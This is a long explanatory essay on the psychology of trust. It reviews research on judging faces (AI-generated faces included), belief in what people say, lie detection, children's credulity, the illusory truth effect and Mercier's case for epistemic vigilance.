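Experience with real faces is a less clear guide to whom to trust, because appearance rarely predicts character. Children can still learn from how other people react to a face. In *Young children learn first impressions of faces through social referencing* (Eggleston, Geangu and colleagues, 2021), 120 children aged five to seven saw pairs of unfamiliar children's faces and watched onlookers react happily to one face and fearfully to the other. When asked who was nicer, the children chose the face that had drawn happy reactions 5.25 times out of eight on average, compared with the four expected from guessing.

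These children did not extend the preference to a blend of four such faces. A second group of 40 did extend it when 70 per cent of each new face came from one they had already seen, choosing correctly 5.18 times out of eight on average. The effects are modest, but they suggest how a community could come to share a mistaken impression of people most of its members have never met.

### Why twins disagree about faces

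A twin study is another way to look for inherited responses. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, and both kinds usually grow up in one home. Identical twins would agree much more than fraternal twins if genes caused people to differ in whom they find trustworthy, and both kinds would agree closely if the home caused the differences. Sutherland, Burton and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences in trust evaluations are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*, found that the differences came mostly from experiences that twins do not share. By contrast, differences in the ability to recognise faces come mostly from genes.

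A twin study explains why people differ, so it cannot rule out a response that everyone inherits. Genes give nearly all humans two legs, but most differences in the number of legs come from accidents and surgery, so a twin study of legs would find that the environment matters most. The University of Aberdeen's *Once bitten, twice shy......twins study sheds light on trust*, which gives the number of twins as 1,264, therefore goes too far when it infers from their disagreements that genetics has no overarching effect. The study of faces helps to explain each rater's personal response to particular faces, which made up 15.6 per cent of the variation in the figures from Hester and colleagues, but not the 10 per cent that raters have in common.

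Cook and Over (2020), in *A learning model can explain both shared and idiosyncratic first impressions*, think that learning can explain the shared part of first impressions too. Storybooks, films and art give heroes and villains characteristic faces, and children in the same society see many of the same examples. Faces also have low *cue validity*, meaning that they poorly predict the character people read into them, and Cook and Over doubt that natural selection would have produced such an inaccurate mechanism.

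A live expression can be just as uninformative. In a game that Qi and He analysed, observers watched a video feed of another player's face for three seconds while that player decided which number to report. The observers then guessed whether the report was a lie, and were right 49.8 per cent of the time. They were judging single lies, many of them told on instruction, so the result concerns honesty in the moment more than character.

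Judgements of trustworthiness from faces could be inaccurate and still have an evolutionary origin, because a face at rest can resemble an expression. *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases* explains that raised eyebrows and an upturned mouth make a neutral face look trustworthy, while brows that suggest anger make it look untrustworthy. A useful response to real smiles and scowls could also be triggered by people whose bone structure happens to resemble those expressions. Selection would then have favoured the response to expressions, and the misjudgements of character would be a by-product.

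Sutherland, Collova and colleagues, who ran the twin study, answer in *Reply to Cook and Over* that evolved and learned mechanisms are not mutually exclusive. Cook and Over predict that if mass media make impressions more alike, people in some societies outside the industrialised West should disagree more among themselves. Testing this could help to separate the two mechanisms. The international ratings do not settle it, because the small share for country and region reflects differences between societies, not disagreement within them.

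### When people know how someone has behaved

A fixed response would persist despite contrary information about the person. Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012), in *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, tested this with money at stake, so they measured reliance as well as impressions. In a trust game, an investor receives a sum and can give any part of it to a trustee. The amount given is tripled, and the trustee decides how much to return, if anything. All the participants were investors, and the trustees were computer-generated faces that the experimenters passed off as real players. Each face had a trustworthy-looking version and an untrustworthy-looking one, three standard deviations above and below the original on the model's scale.

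Fifteen people who saw only the faces invested an average of 61.9 of their 100 virtual pounds in the trustworthy-looking versions and 43.7 in the others, a difference of 42 per cent. A repeat with 20 people and £5 at stake produced a difference of 40 per cent. In another experiment, 52 people also saw a summary of how the trustee had treated earlier investors. They invested 67.4 pounds in trustees with a good record and 20.7 in trustees with a bad one. The face still made a difference, but the gap between the two versions was only 2.8 pounds, or 6 per cent, compared with 18.2 pounds in the first experiment.

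Information about past behaviour thus removed about 85 per cent of the face's effect. That figure is rough, because the two experiments had different participants and the records were unusually easy to interpret. Even so, other knowledge can strongly affect how much people rely on a face. The remaining effect was small but persistent, and it helped trustees with good and bad records about equally.

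Rezlescu and colleagues call the features "unfakeable" because people cannot change their bone structure at will. But when they had raters score the faces from 1 (angry) to 7 (happy), the trustworthy-looking versions averaged 5.9 and the others 3.6. These faces came from the same model as the ones in the infant studies, so apparent expression, which anyone can fake by smiling, may account for some of the investment too.

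People also adjust how much they rely on someone as they learn about that person first-hand. Rezlescu and colleagues describe an earlier game in which investors met the same trustees fifteen times. Looks had no significant effect overall, although among trustees who repaid their investors, the trustworthy-looking ones still received more. *Trust or Distrust* (Zhou, Hu and Wang, 2023) reports that investors went by a player's current behaviour when it conflicted with the player's expression. *Are Rich People Perceived as More Trustworthy?* (2018) reports that apparent wealth also changes how people judge a face and how they behave in the game.

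New information does not always erase a first impression. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* (2025) found that a job candidate who apologised in an interview made a better first impression than one who issued a denial. Later good news raised trust in both by a similar amount, so the apologetic candidate was still trusted more.

Liking seems harder to shift than reliance. In *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations* (2016), players rated partners who had cheated as less likeable than partners who had cooperated, but the partner's looks mattered far more. Partial eta squared, the share of variation an effect explains after setting aside the other effects, was 0.83 for looks and 0.13 for cheating. Someone could therefore still like a cheat but refuse to invest with them again. Marini, Paglieri and colleagues (2022) report in *Facial impression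 of trustworthiness biases statement credibility unless suppressed by facemask* that a trustworthy-looking face also makes a statement more credible, unless a mask covers the face.

An accusation of fraud slightly lowers how trustworthy a face seems. Alberts and Castel (2025), in *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults*, had 96 students and 96 older adults rate the trustworthiness of 36 faces from 0 to 10. They then told participants that some of the people pictured had committed a scam and that others had not. Ratings of the supposed scammers fell from 4.78 to 4.09. Ratings of faces shown without any information also fell, from 5.30 to 5.02, so the accusation itself may account for only about 0.4 points of the drop.

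Many participants had probably forgotten who the scammers were by the time they rated the faces again, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that people trust a face even when they know it belongs to a scammer. In the memory test, participants matched faces with the right label only 62 to 72 per cent of the time, depending on their age and the kind of face, when guessing would give 50.

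### Faces made by AI

In 2017 Balas and Pacella found that people rated computer-made faces as less trustworthy than real ones, and suggested that viewers treated them as outsiders. Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, later produced better faces. In a GAN, one neural network generates images while another classifies images as real or generated, and the first improves until the second regularly classifies its images as real. In 2022 Nightingale and Farid found that viewers could not tell GAN faces from real ones and rated them as more trustworthy. *AI Hyperrealism*, by Miller, Steward and colleagues, then showed that people judged White AI faces to be human more often than they did actual human faces, and that the people who made the most mistakes were also the most confident.

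*Diffusion models*, which came later, learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* (McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues, 2026) compared diffusion faces with GAN faces and real photographs. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* gives the main figures. When 169 people judged whether each of 96 faces was real, they were right 58.4 per cent of the time. A new group rated faces from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy). Real faces averaged 4.03, GAN faces 4.36 and diffusion faces 4.70.

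People rated the artificial faces as more trustworthy than the real ones, but none of the three kinds got close to full trust. Four is the midpoint of the scale, so people were neutral about the real faces and slightly positive about the diffusion faces. The gap of 0.67 points is about a ninth of the scale's range. The ratings reflect only impressions, since the participants risked nothing.

People found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces but trusted them more, so greater realism cannot explain the extra trust. McGuire suggests that judgements of realism and trustworthiness may depend on different psychological mechanisms.

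The source of the pictures might also matter. The diffusion faces came from Adobe Firefly, which Adobe trained on stock photographs and openly licensed images, and the real ones came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Stock photographs often show well-groomed people smiling in good light. If the diffusion faces smiled more than the real ones, the ratings could reflect expression rather than facial structure, the same problem as in the infant studies.

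Some artificial faces still look less honest to people than real ones. Half of the faces that Alberts and Castel showed were artificial versions of real ones. The students rated the artificial faces 3.83 out of 10 for honesty and the real faces 4.97. Relative to the length of the scale, that gap is as large as the one between McGuire's diffusion and real faces, but McGuire's diffusion faces scored higher than the real ones. The older adults rated the artificial faces 5.14 and the real faces 5.39, which was not a reliable difference.

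The software probably explains the conflict. These faces came from FaceGen, a modelling program whose images are less photorealistic than those of a GAN or a diffusion model, and the pictures showed only the face. The results of McGuire and colleagues therefore apply to particular generators and picture sets, and people do not trust a face more simply because it is artificial.

### Typical or exaggerated?

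A test of exaggeration compares an artificial face with the best natural one, but McGuire and colleagues compared averages. An AI face can be trusted more than the average real face without being trusted more than the most trusted real faces.

Many researchers think that AI faces seem trustworthy because they are typical. One theory is that the brain stores faces in a kind of space with a prototype at its centre, and that faces near the centre seem familiar and therefore trustworthy. Research on real faces gives this some support. Leger, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the roles of shape prototypicality and sexual dimorphism*, found that people rated faces with distinctive shapes as less trustworthy, while masculinity or femininity of shape made no significant difference.

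Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, measured how typical the faces in McGuire's collection were. The collection held 400 real, 400 GAN and 400 diffusion faces, with equal numbers of men and women from four racial groups. Software located 478 landmarks on each face, and the researchers lined the faces up and scaled them to a common size. For each combination of gender and race they averaged the landmarks of the real faces to make a prototype. A face's distance from its prototype is

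D = √(‖x₁ − m₁‖² + ‖x₂ − m₂‖² + … + ‖x₄₇₈ − m₄₇₈‖²)

where x₁ is the position of the first landmark on the face, m₁ is its position on the prototype, and so on. The smaller D is, the more average the face. Real faces had a mean distance of 0.053, GAN faces 0.046 and diffusion faces 0.047. In shape, then, the artificial faces lay closer to the centre than the real ones did, even though the real ones defined the centre. The gulls' striped rod lay outside the range of real bills, but these faces mostly fell well inside the range of real faces.

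Averageness explains little of the extra trust, however. Ivory and Nightingale looked separately at 24 combinations of source, gender and race. Trust rose with averageness in ten of them, fell in one and showed no significant trend in thirteen. With 24 tests, one of these trends could easily be due to chance. Five of the ten rises were among GAN faces, and the steepest was for White women, at 0.66 points for each standard deviation of averageness.

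Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much averageness contributes to the trust advantage of artificial faces. GAN faces were about half a standard deviation more average than real faces, and their trust ratings rose by a mean of 0.29 points per standard deviation of averageness across the eight groups. Multiplying the two gives about 0.15 points, less than half of the 0.33-point advantage that GAN faces had over real ones. For diffusion faces, the mean slope is 0.17, and the same calculation gives less than 0.1 points of their 0.67-point advantage. Diffusion faces were also no more average than GAN faces, yet people trusted them more.

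The way GANs work may explain why averageness mattered more for GAN faces. Operators often restrict a GAN to the middle of the range of faces it could produce, because faces from the edges tend to have flaws. This technique, called the *truncation trick*, makes the faces less varied. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that it concentrates GAN faces in the region that people find trustworthy, and that diffusion models, which do not use the trick, produce a more natural spread. They call this explanation speculative.

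Averageness does not explain realism either. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) repeats an earlier proposal that AI faces look real because people see them as more average and familiar. Ivory and Nightingale found no group in which more average faces were significantly harder to classify. The faces people see as average may not be the ones that are geometrically average, or something else may be misleading them.

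The landmarks record only shape, not skin, lighting or hair, any of which AI portraits could exaggerate. A better test would strengthen one cue in steps, as Ross-Smith did with the thickness of the rod, and look for the point at which trust levels off or drops. Oosterhof and Todorov's model makes this possible in principle, but faces more than three standard deviations from the middle of its trustworthiness scale begin to look plainly happy at the trustworthy end and angry at the other. The trust games compared only the two ends of the permitted range, so they cannot show whether investment was still rising at the trustworthy end.

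### Telling people that a face is artificial

Few people can tell unaided whether a portrait is artificial, though many think they can. The Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 125 people, including 36 "super-recognisers" with exceptional memories for faces. People can therefore be wrong about a picture's origin, which lets researchers test whether knowing the origin affects the response.

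Being told that a face is artificial can change how people respond to it. Alberts and Castel report a 2023 finding by Liefooghe and colleagues that people rated faces labelled "artificial" as less trustworthy than faces labelled as real. Such information may also affect early stages of processing. In an experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues, people saw real photographs, each described as either authentic or AI-generated. When they believed that a smile was fake, the usual emotional response in early brain activity largely disappeared, and later activity suggested a more effortful appraisal. Their response to angry faces did not change. A mechanism unaffected by knowledge would have responded to the smile regardless, but what people know may have less influence on their response to anger.

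Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, tested the effect of labels separately from whether the faces were real. Thirty people looked at real and AI faces that were labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human" or left unlabelled, and some of the labels were wrong. Brain responses hardly differed between real and AI faces. Labelled faces tended to produce a stronger response at 200 to 350 milliseconds, most clearly when the label was right. Wrong labels tended to produce a stronger response slightly later, which the researchers interpret as re-evaluation.

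Both differences were less than a fifth of a microvolt, and the range of plausible values for each included zero. Participants gave no trust ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether a label makes people more cautious. A label also works only if someone adds it, and a scammer with an invented identity has no reason to add one.

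## Believing what other people say

Most of what people know about history, medicine or distant countries comes from what others have said or written. People can keep their money when they meet a trustworthy-looking stranger, but it is less clear that they can understand a sentence without believing it, at least for a moment. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has argued for something very close to the view that understanding a claim is enough to trigger belief. If it were, anyone able to form a sentence could set off the trust response.

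### Understanding a claim as accepting it

Gilbert took the idea from Spinoza. Descartes thought the mind first considers an idea neutrally and then accepts or rejects it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already means accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two views to ways of labelling books in a library that holds very little fiction. Descartes's librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on everything else, so a book without a tag is one that nobody has assessed. Spinoza's librarian saves effort by tagging only the fiction, so a new novel that nobody has read looks the same as a work of fact.

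Both librarians give the same answers once they have finished, so Gilbert and colleagues tried to interrupt people before they finished. In the first experiment, 35 students at the University of Texas tried to learn words they believed were Hopi, a Native American language. A screen showed a sentence such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds and, after a pause, the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after this word appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they tried to recall which sentences were true.

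In the second experiment, women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy. In the third, students memorised facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged sentences about it. They had speed-read some of these sentences about ten seconds earlier, without judging them.

| What students judged | Disruption | True items correct, without / with disruption | False items correct, without / with disruption |
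| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meanings of invented words | Tone after the verdict | 55% / 58% | 55% / 35% |
| Sincerity of smiles | Tone after the face and verdict | 60% / 65% | 65% / 35% |
| Facts about glarks | Speed-reading the sentence beforehand | 91.6% / 95.9% | 83.1% / 75.5% |

Disruption made students worse only at false items, as Spinoza's model predicts. A habit of guessing "true" does not explain this, because when students in the first experiment were shown new sentences, they wrongly called 8 per cent of them false and only 3 per cent true.

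The evidence does not fully support the theory, though. In the first experiment, correct answers to false sentences fell by 20 percentage points, but the share that students called true rose by only 12 points, from 21 to 33 per cent. That rise narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students' other wrong answers were that they had received no verdict or had never seen the sentence.

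The second experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether other knowledge can influence the response. On some trials the verdict appeared before the smile, and learning in advance that a smile was false did not help the women. But the analysis covered only 18 women, and each judged just one interrupted face per combination of verdict and timing, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

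Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone later extended the work to decisions with larger consequences. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), people read false information about a criminal defendant, and the information affected the sentences recommended by those who had to do a second task while reading.

### Claims that listeners can check

Sperber and colleagues think Gilbert got his results because people have no prior opinion about what "twyrin" means and little reason to care. Checking a claim takes effort, and learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells people nothing they can use. They cite experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) that resembled Gilbert's but found no automatic acceptance when the statements were informative if false, as "Patrick is a good father" would be.

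Prior knowledge also makes a difference. In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) repeated Gilbert's first experiment with 36 students in Germany, using statements about the real world. Some statements concerned common knowledge, such as the false claim that soft soap is edible, and others were obscure, such as the claim that toothpaste contains sulphur. For obscure false statements, the distracting tone lowered correct answers from 55 to 45 per cent, much as Gilbert would predict. For familiar false statements, correct answers fell only from 83 to 79 per cent. This drop came close to significance, so the experiment does not prove that knowledge protects people completely. In a second experiment, which used only familiar statements, 38 students got 82 per cent right with or without the tone, whether they were trying to judge the statements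 or just memorise them.

The third experiment tested whether people check claims even when the truth is irrelevant to their task. Thirty-two students watched three-word sentences appear one word at a time and judged whether a word was spelled correctly. When the last word was spelled correctly, they took 744 milliseconds to answer "yes" if it completed a true sentence and 893 if it completed a false one. When the right answer was "no", the delay was only 46 milliseconds. Richter and colleagues infer that the readers had noticed the falsehood and begun to respond "no" to it, which interfered with saying "yes" to the spelling. The researchers had matched the true and false sentences for how closely the words were associated, so an odd pairing of words does not account for the delay.

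Something similar happens when people read stories. Richter and colleagues describe work by Murray Singer in which readers slowed down at sentences that were false given the context and their own knowledge, although they were not trying to check anything. In an earlier experiment, people read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and the fire grew hotter. They were then quicker to answer whether water extinguishes fire, apparently because they had already recalled that fact to make sense of the story.

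Suspicion can also work quickly. Schul, Mayo and Burnstein taught people to associate one type of face, round-eyed or narrow-eyed, with true messages and the other with false ones. While people looked at a face they had learned to distrust, reading "hollow" helped them classify "full" a tenth of a second later. Opposites helped more than words of similar meaning. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, a review of such findings, concludes that people have effective and spontaneous ways of rejecting information.

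Both sides of the dispute therefore involve automatic processing. Quickly checking a statement against what one knows seems to be as involuntary as reading, and like reading it depends on learning. But the check only tests whether the statement fits what the person already believes. A reader with a misconception would presumably stumble over a correct statement that contradicts it, and a lie that agrees with everything the listener knows would pass the check.

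### How well people detect lies

To catch a plausible lie, a listener needs some sign that the speaker is dishonest, and people are poor at finding one. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig, 2011) reports that in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of 206 studies, people classified an average of 54 per cent of statements correctly, when guessing would give 50. One common explanation is that people hold false stereotypes about how liars behave. Behaviour may also be a weak indicator of lying, in which case more accurate stereotypes would not help much.

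Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, estimated people's ability to tell lies from truths at about 0.40 standard deviations, slightly larger than a typical effect in social psychology. People judged lies they could hear more accurately than lies they could only see, so watching a speaker's face seems to add less than one might expect.

People's errors lean towards belief. They accepted about 61 per cent of true statements and rejected about 48 per cent of lies. With equal numbers of each, they must have believed about 57 per cent of everything they heard. This preference for belief is mild, but the participants knew that some speakers were lying and the experimenters had asked them to judge, a prompt that people don't get in ordinary conversation.

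The communication researcher Timothy Levine built *truth-default theory* on this tendency, drawing partly on Gilbert's work. According to the theory, people assume statements are honest unless something makes them suspicious. Levine at first thought the tendency came from flawed or lazy thinking, but he later decided that it was adaptive and usually led people to the right conclusion, because most statements are honest.

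A formula from Park and Levine shows how much depends on that last condition. Let T be the share of true statements that a listener believes, L the share of lies that the listener rejects, and q the proportion of statements that are lies. Then

accuracy = (1 − q) × T + q × L

A listener who believes 75 per cent of true statements and 65 per cent of lies judges 75 per cent of the truths and 35 per cent of the lies correctly. If half of all statements are lies, as in most experiments, the listener's overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.35, or 55 per cent. If only 5 per cent are lies, accuracy rises to 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.35, or 73 per cent, even though the listener is no better at telling lies from truths.

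Someone who believed everything would score 50 per cent in the first setting and 95 per cent in the second. With these numbers, judging each statement is more accurate than believing everything only when lies make up more than about 42 per cent of statements. This comparison counts every mistake equally, but believing one lie about an investment can do more harm than a hundred needless doubts. Although accuracy rises to 73 per cent in the second setting, the listener is no better protected against any particular liar, since they believe 65 per cent of lies in both settings.

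In *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (2014), Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the prediction in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the proportion of honest messages, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether or not they already knew the speaker. The straight line implies that people rejected about the same share of lies however many there were, since growing suspicion should have bent it. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) also considers the proportion of honest messages in its re-examination of Bond and DePaulo's data, because nearly all the studies behind the 54 per cent figure used equal numbers of truths and lies.

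Levine reports that he has never found a bias towards disbelief in his own data, but other researchers have found one in theirs. Meissner and Kassin (2002) linked training or experience in police, parole or social work to a tendency to judge that people are lying. People also lean towards doubt when they judge news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, and they were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. Whether people default to belief or doubt therefore depends on the situation, such as whether they are in a conversation or reading a headline, and apparently on the listener's job as well.

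The gap of 1.12 is also much larger than the 0.40 for detecting lies. The two figures come from different kinds of measurement, but the contrast makes sense if people can check a news story against what they know about the world and lack similar knowledge about a stranger's honesty.

Sperber and colleagues object to any theory of default trust on the grounds that people must already be paying some attention to recognise when a claim needs examining. They suggest that listeners assess whether to believe a speaker while working out what the speaker means. Levine's theory could accommodate this if the assessment usually stays at a low level. Gilbert's theory has more difficulty, because it holds that people accept a claim before they assess it.

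### Children and a single misleading speaker

Young children have had less time than adults to learn caution, so a fixed tendency to believe should be easiest to see in them. Researchers usually test this by letting a child choose which of two speakers to believe. In the procedure described in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, the child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. The two then disagree about something the child does not know.

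In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) tested which speakers three- and four-year-olds trust to name unfamiliar objects. Children who could consistently say which speaker had been reliable or unreliable then preferred the reliable speaker's names. Pasquini (2007) cites two further studies in which preschoolers used past accuracy to decide whom to trust. Four-year-olds even ignored a reliable speaker who contradicted what they had seen.

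Three-year-olds are less selective than four-year-olds about whom they trust. In *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy*, some children chose between an accurate speaker and a neutral one, who drew attention to objects without naming them, while others chose between an inaccurate speaker and a neutral one. Four-year-olds were selective in both cases, but three-year-olds only when one speaker had made mistakes. Three-year-olds seem to assume that speakers are accurate and to trust them less after they get things wrong, which resembles Spinoza's view that people believe claims by default and mark only the false ones.

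Children are much more credulous when there is only one speaker and nobody contradicts her. The Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They’re Told* describes an experiment in which Vikram Jaswal and colleagues (2010) hid a sticker under one of two coloured cups and let three-year-olds search under one. The experimenter falsely told some children that the sticker was under the other cup, and for others she silently placed an arrow on the wrong cup. Each child played eight times, with new cups each time. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look elsewhere. Of the 16 who heard the false statement, nine looked where the adult told them to all eight times and never found a sticker.

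Jaswal concluded that young children have a specific bias to believe what people say. On this evidence, three-year-olds seem less flexible than gull chicks, which peck less at a bill that never feeds them. But a three-year-old has already heard a huge number of statements, most of them true, so the bias could still be learned.

The contrast with the arrow may also mean less than it seems to. Children who avoid the arrow could have stopped trusting the adult, or they could have decided that the arrow marks the empty cup. Mascaro and Sperber (2019), in *The pragmatic role of trust in young children’s interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, devised a test to distinguish these explanations. Three- and four-year-olds looked for a woollen pompom in one of two boxes while a puppet turned an arrow towards the empty one. The experimenter told them that this puppet was mean and did not want them to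 find the pompom. Then a nice puppet, which wanted them to find it, took over the arrow. Children who had only distrusted the mean puppet should then have followed the arrow.

Of the 28 children, 11 followed the arrow less after seeing where the pompom had been. Their rate fell from 95 per cent of trials to 23 per cent. It stayed low with the nice puppet, at 18 per cent, compared with 94 per cent among children who had met only the nice puppet. An experiment with a square of paper instead of an arrow gave similar results.

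Mascaro and Sperber think that the children kept trusting the puppets and changed their minds about what the arrow meant. They accept that the children may instead have become stuck in a habit of avoiding the arrow. Either way, avoiding the arrow does not prove distrust. On their view, children already know what spoken words mean, so they do not reinterpret them. The same goes for pointing, since three-year-olds in an earlier study also kept following a misleading finger. If trust has a trigger, it is therefore a familiar attempt to communicate, whether or not it is spoken.

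Some of the persistence may come from difficulty holding back a habitual response. In *Can't stop believing*, 58 children aged two and a half to three and a half each watched an event with an adult, who then contradicted what they had both seen. The children who repeatedly sided with the adult did worse on a separate task that required suppressing an impulse.

A child's words and choices don't always reflect what the child believes. *The Quest for Truth* (2025) describes children who had tested a surprising claim and so knew it was wrong. Depending on the experimenter, 29 or 43 per cent of them still agreed with it. Politeness could explain that, but it explains the sticker game less convincingly, because children there appeared to lose a prize by agreeing with the adult.

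Young children's credulity fades within a few years. Mascaro and Sperber cite research in which three-year-olds believed a speaker even after hearing that he always lied, while four-year-olds did not. Four-year-olds still believed someone who did not want to help them, but five-year-olds did not. *Epistemology for Beginners* (2015) proposes that young children can already recognise a falsehood, but that their trusting disposition often hides this ability. If so, children who become less credulous are learning when to use a skill they already have.

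### Hearing it again

People can also find a claim more credible simply because they have met it before. In experiments on this *illusory truth effect*, people read a set of statements and later rate the truth of a mixture of old and new ones, and they tend to rate the old ones as truer. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated the difference at 0.37 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average repeated statement would score higher than about 64 per cent of new ones. The estimate was 0.53 in the previous meta-analysis, from 2010.

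Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, report that repetition raises belief in fake headlines, in implausible claims and even in claims that contradict what people already know. It also makes people more willing to share a headline. There seem to be exceptions, however. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the new meta-analysis, one reviewer cites studies that did not find the effect for highly implausible claims or for headlines phrased as questions.

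One explanation, from Gilbert's theory, is that people believed the statement when they first read it and never went on to reject it. *Illusory implications* (2025) also presents the main alternative, *fluency*, which is the ease with which people process something. A statement is easier to take in the second time, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. The reviewer points out that ease is a reasonable cue, because true statements are often easy to process when they fit with what people know and what others say. People go wrong here because they don't notice that the ease came from repetition. Fluency could also explain Gilbert's glark experiment, in which students read a sentence and judged it ten seconds later, much as people do in studies of repetition.

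Researchers disagree about whether people judge a statement first by its familiarity or by what they know. Fazio and colleagues proposed that people consult their knowledge only when a statement does not feel familiar. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports two new experiments with 324 people, and the results support the reverse order, in which familiarity matters only when knowledge gives no answer. If so, people could still accept a repeated falsehood when they fail to recall the relevant fact.

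Repetition increases belief, but with diminishing returns. Cognition Today's *Repetition Tricks us into Liking & Believing Anything* describes an experiment in which people saw trivia statements between one and 27 times and rated them a week later. Ratings kept rising with the number of repetitions, but the largest increase came at the second. Researchers have rarely tested a cue for belief so far beyond a modest level, and in this case the response began to level off early.

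Instructions also affect whether repetition makes statements more believable, which should not happen if the response is sealed off from other knowledge. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found no effect of repetition when people concentrated on accuracy, whether there was little advertising around them or a lot. According to the same reviewer, a 2020 study by Jalbert and colleagues found that a warning reduced the effect if people received it before they first read the statements, but not if they received it just before the final ratings. Warning people before they hear a rumour may therefore work better than correcting it once it has become familiar.

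### Noticing a problem and acting on it

People understand a sentence, compare it with what they know and sense whether it is familiar without deciding to. They are more flexible in how much weight they give to the speaker. By the age of five, children adjust this weight for the speaker's past mistakes and for whether the speaker wants to help. Adults also adjust it for the topic. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, asked 102 Colombian students whether they would turn to an AI system or a person in 30 imagined situations. The students tended to prefer the AI for factual questions and the person for social ones. A model fitted to their choices and response times suggested that they started each question with almost no leaning either way. The students risked nothing by their answers, so the study tested preference more than reliance.

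Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, distinguishes the automatic check of a statement from the disposition to act on what the check finds. A reader may notice that a statement conflicts with something they know but accept it anyway because the author sounds sure. Kubsch argues that this is a particular danger with AI systems, because their fluent, confident prose seems trustworthy whether or not the content is right. The reading-time experiments detect only the check, so they cannot show whether readers act on it. Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the disposition in the case that matters most, when the AI is confidently wrong.

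People can act on a conflict only if there is one to notice. A patient who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness knows as little about the answer as Gilbert's students knew about twyrins, but the answer matters to the patient. If Sperber and colleagues are right about relevance, the patient has a reason to examine it that the students lacked, but will need sources other than their own memory.

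## Propaganda, campaigns and the case that people are hard to fool

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris who worked with Sperber on epistemic vigilance, thinks that people generally believe too little of what they hear. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that advertisers, preachers and propagandists mostly fail, which shows how hard it is to influence people in large numbers. If he is right, nobody can trigger trust on demand across a whole population. Mercier accepts that many people hold false beliefs, but he claims that other people seldom talked them into it.

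### Why listening has to pay

In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier traced the evolutionary argument for vigilance to Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Sending messages and attending to them both take effort. Senders would evolve to stop sending if they did not gain on average, and receivers would evolve to stop listening if they lost on average, much as cave animals lose eyes they have no use for. Humans still talk and listen constantly, so listening must have benefited listeners overall.

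Communication can work even between enemies if the receiver can tell good signals from bad ones. Gazelles hunted by wild dogs sometimes leap up and down on the spot. A lame or sick gazelle cannot do this, so dogs that heed the display avoid chasing gazelles they are unlikely to catch. A mother and her foetus share far more interests, but the foetus has no reliable way to show how much food it needs. Each produces large amounts of hormones to counter the other's, and the foetus ends up with about as much food as it would have received without them.

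Mercier also rejects the idea that early humans were gullible and grew wary as liars improved. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to help them find something. If the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans was similar, early humans ignored most messages and became more receptive as they got better at checking them. He calls the result "open vigilance" to stress that checking lets people accept more information.

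The argument depends on an average, and a little arithmetic shows how much an average can hide. Suppose that a share h of messages harms the listener at a cost c, and that every other message brings a benefit b. Believing everything is better than ignoring everything as long as

(1 − h) × b > h × c

If a good message gains the listener b = 1 and a harmful one loses them c = 9, believing everything is beneficial on average as long as fewer than one message in ten is harmful. If 95 per cent of messages are good ones from friends and relatives, and the other 5 per cent come from strangers who always cheat, then averaged over all messages the listener gains 0.95 from friends and relatives and loses 0.45 to strangers. Selection would not make this listener stop listening, even though strangers fool them every time.

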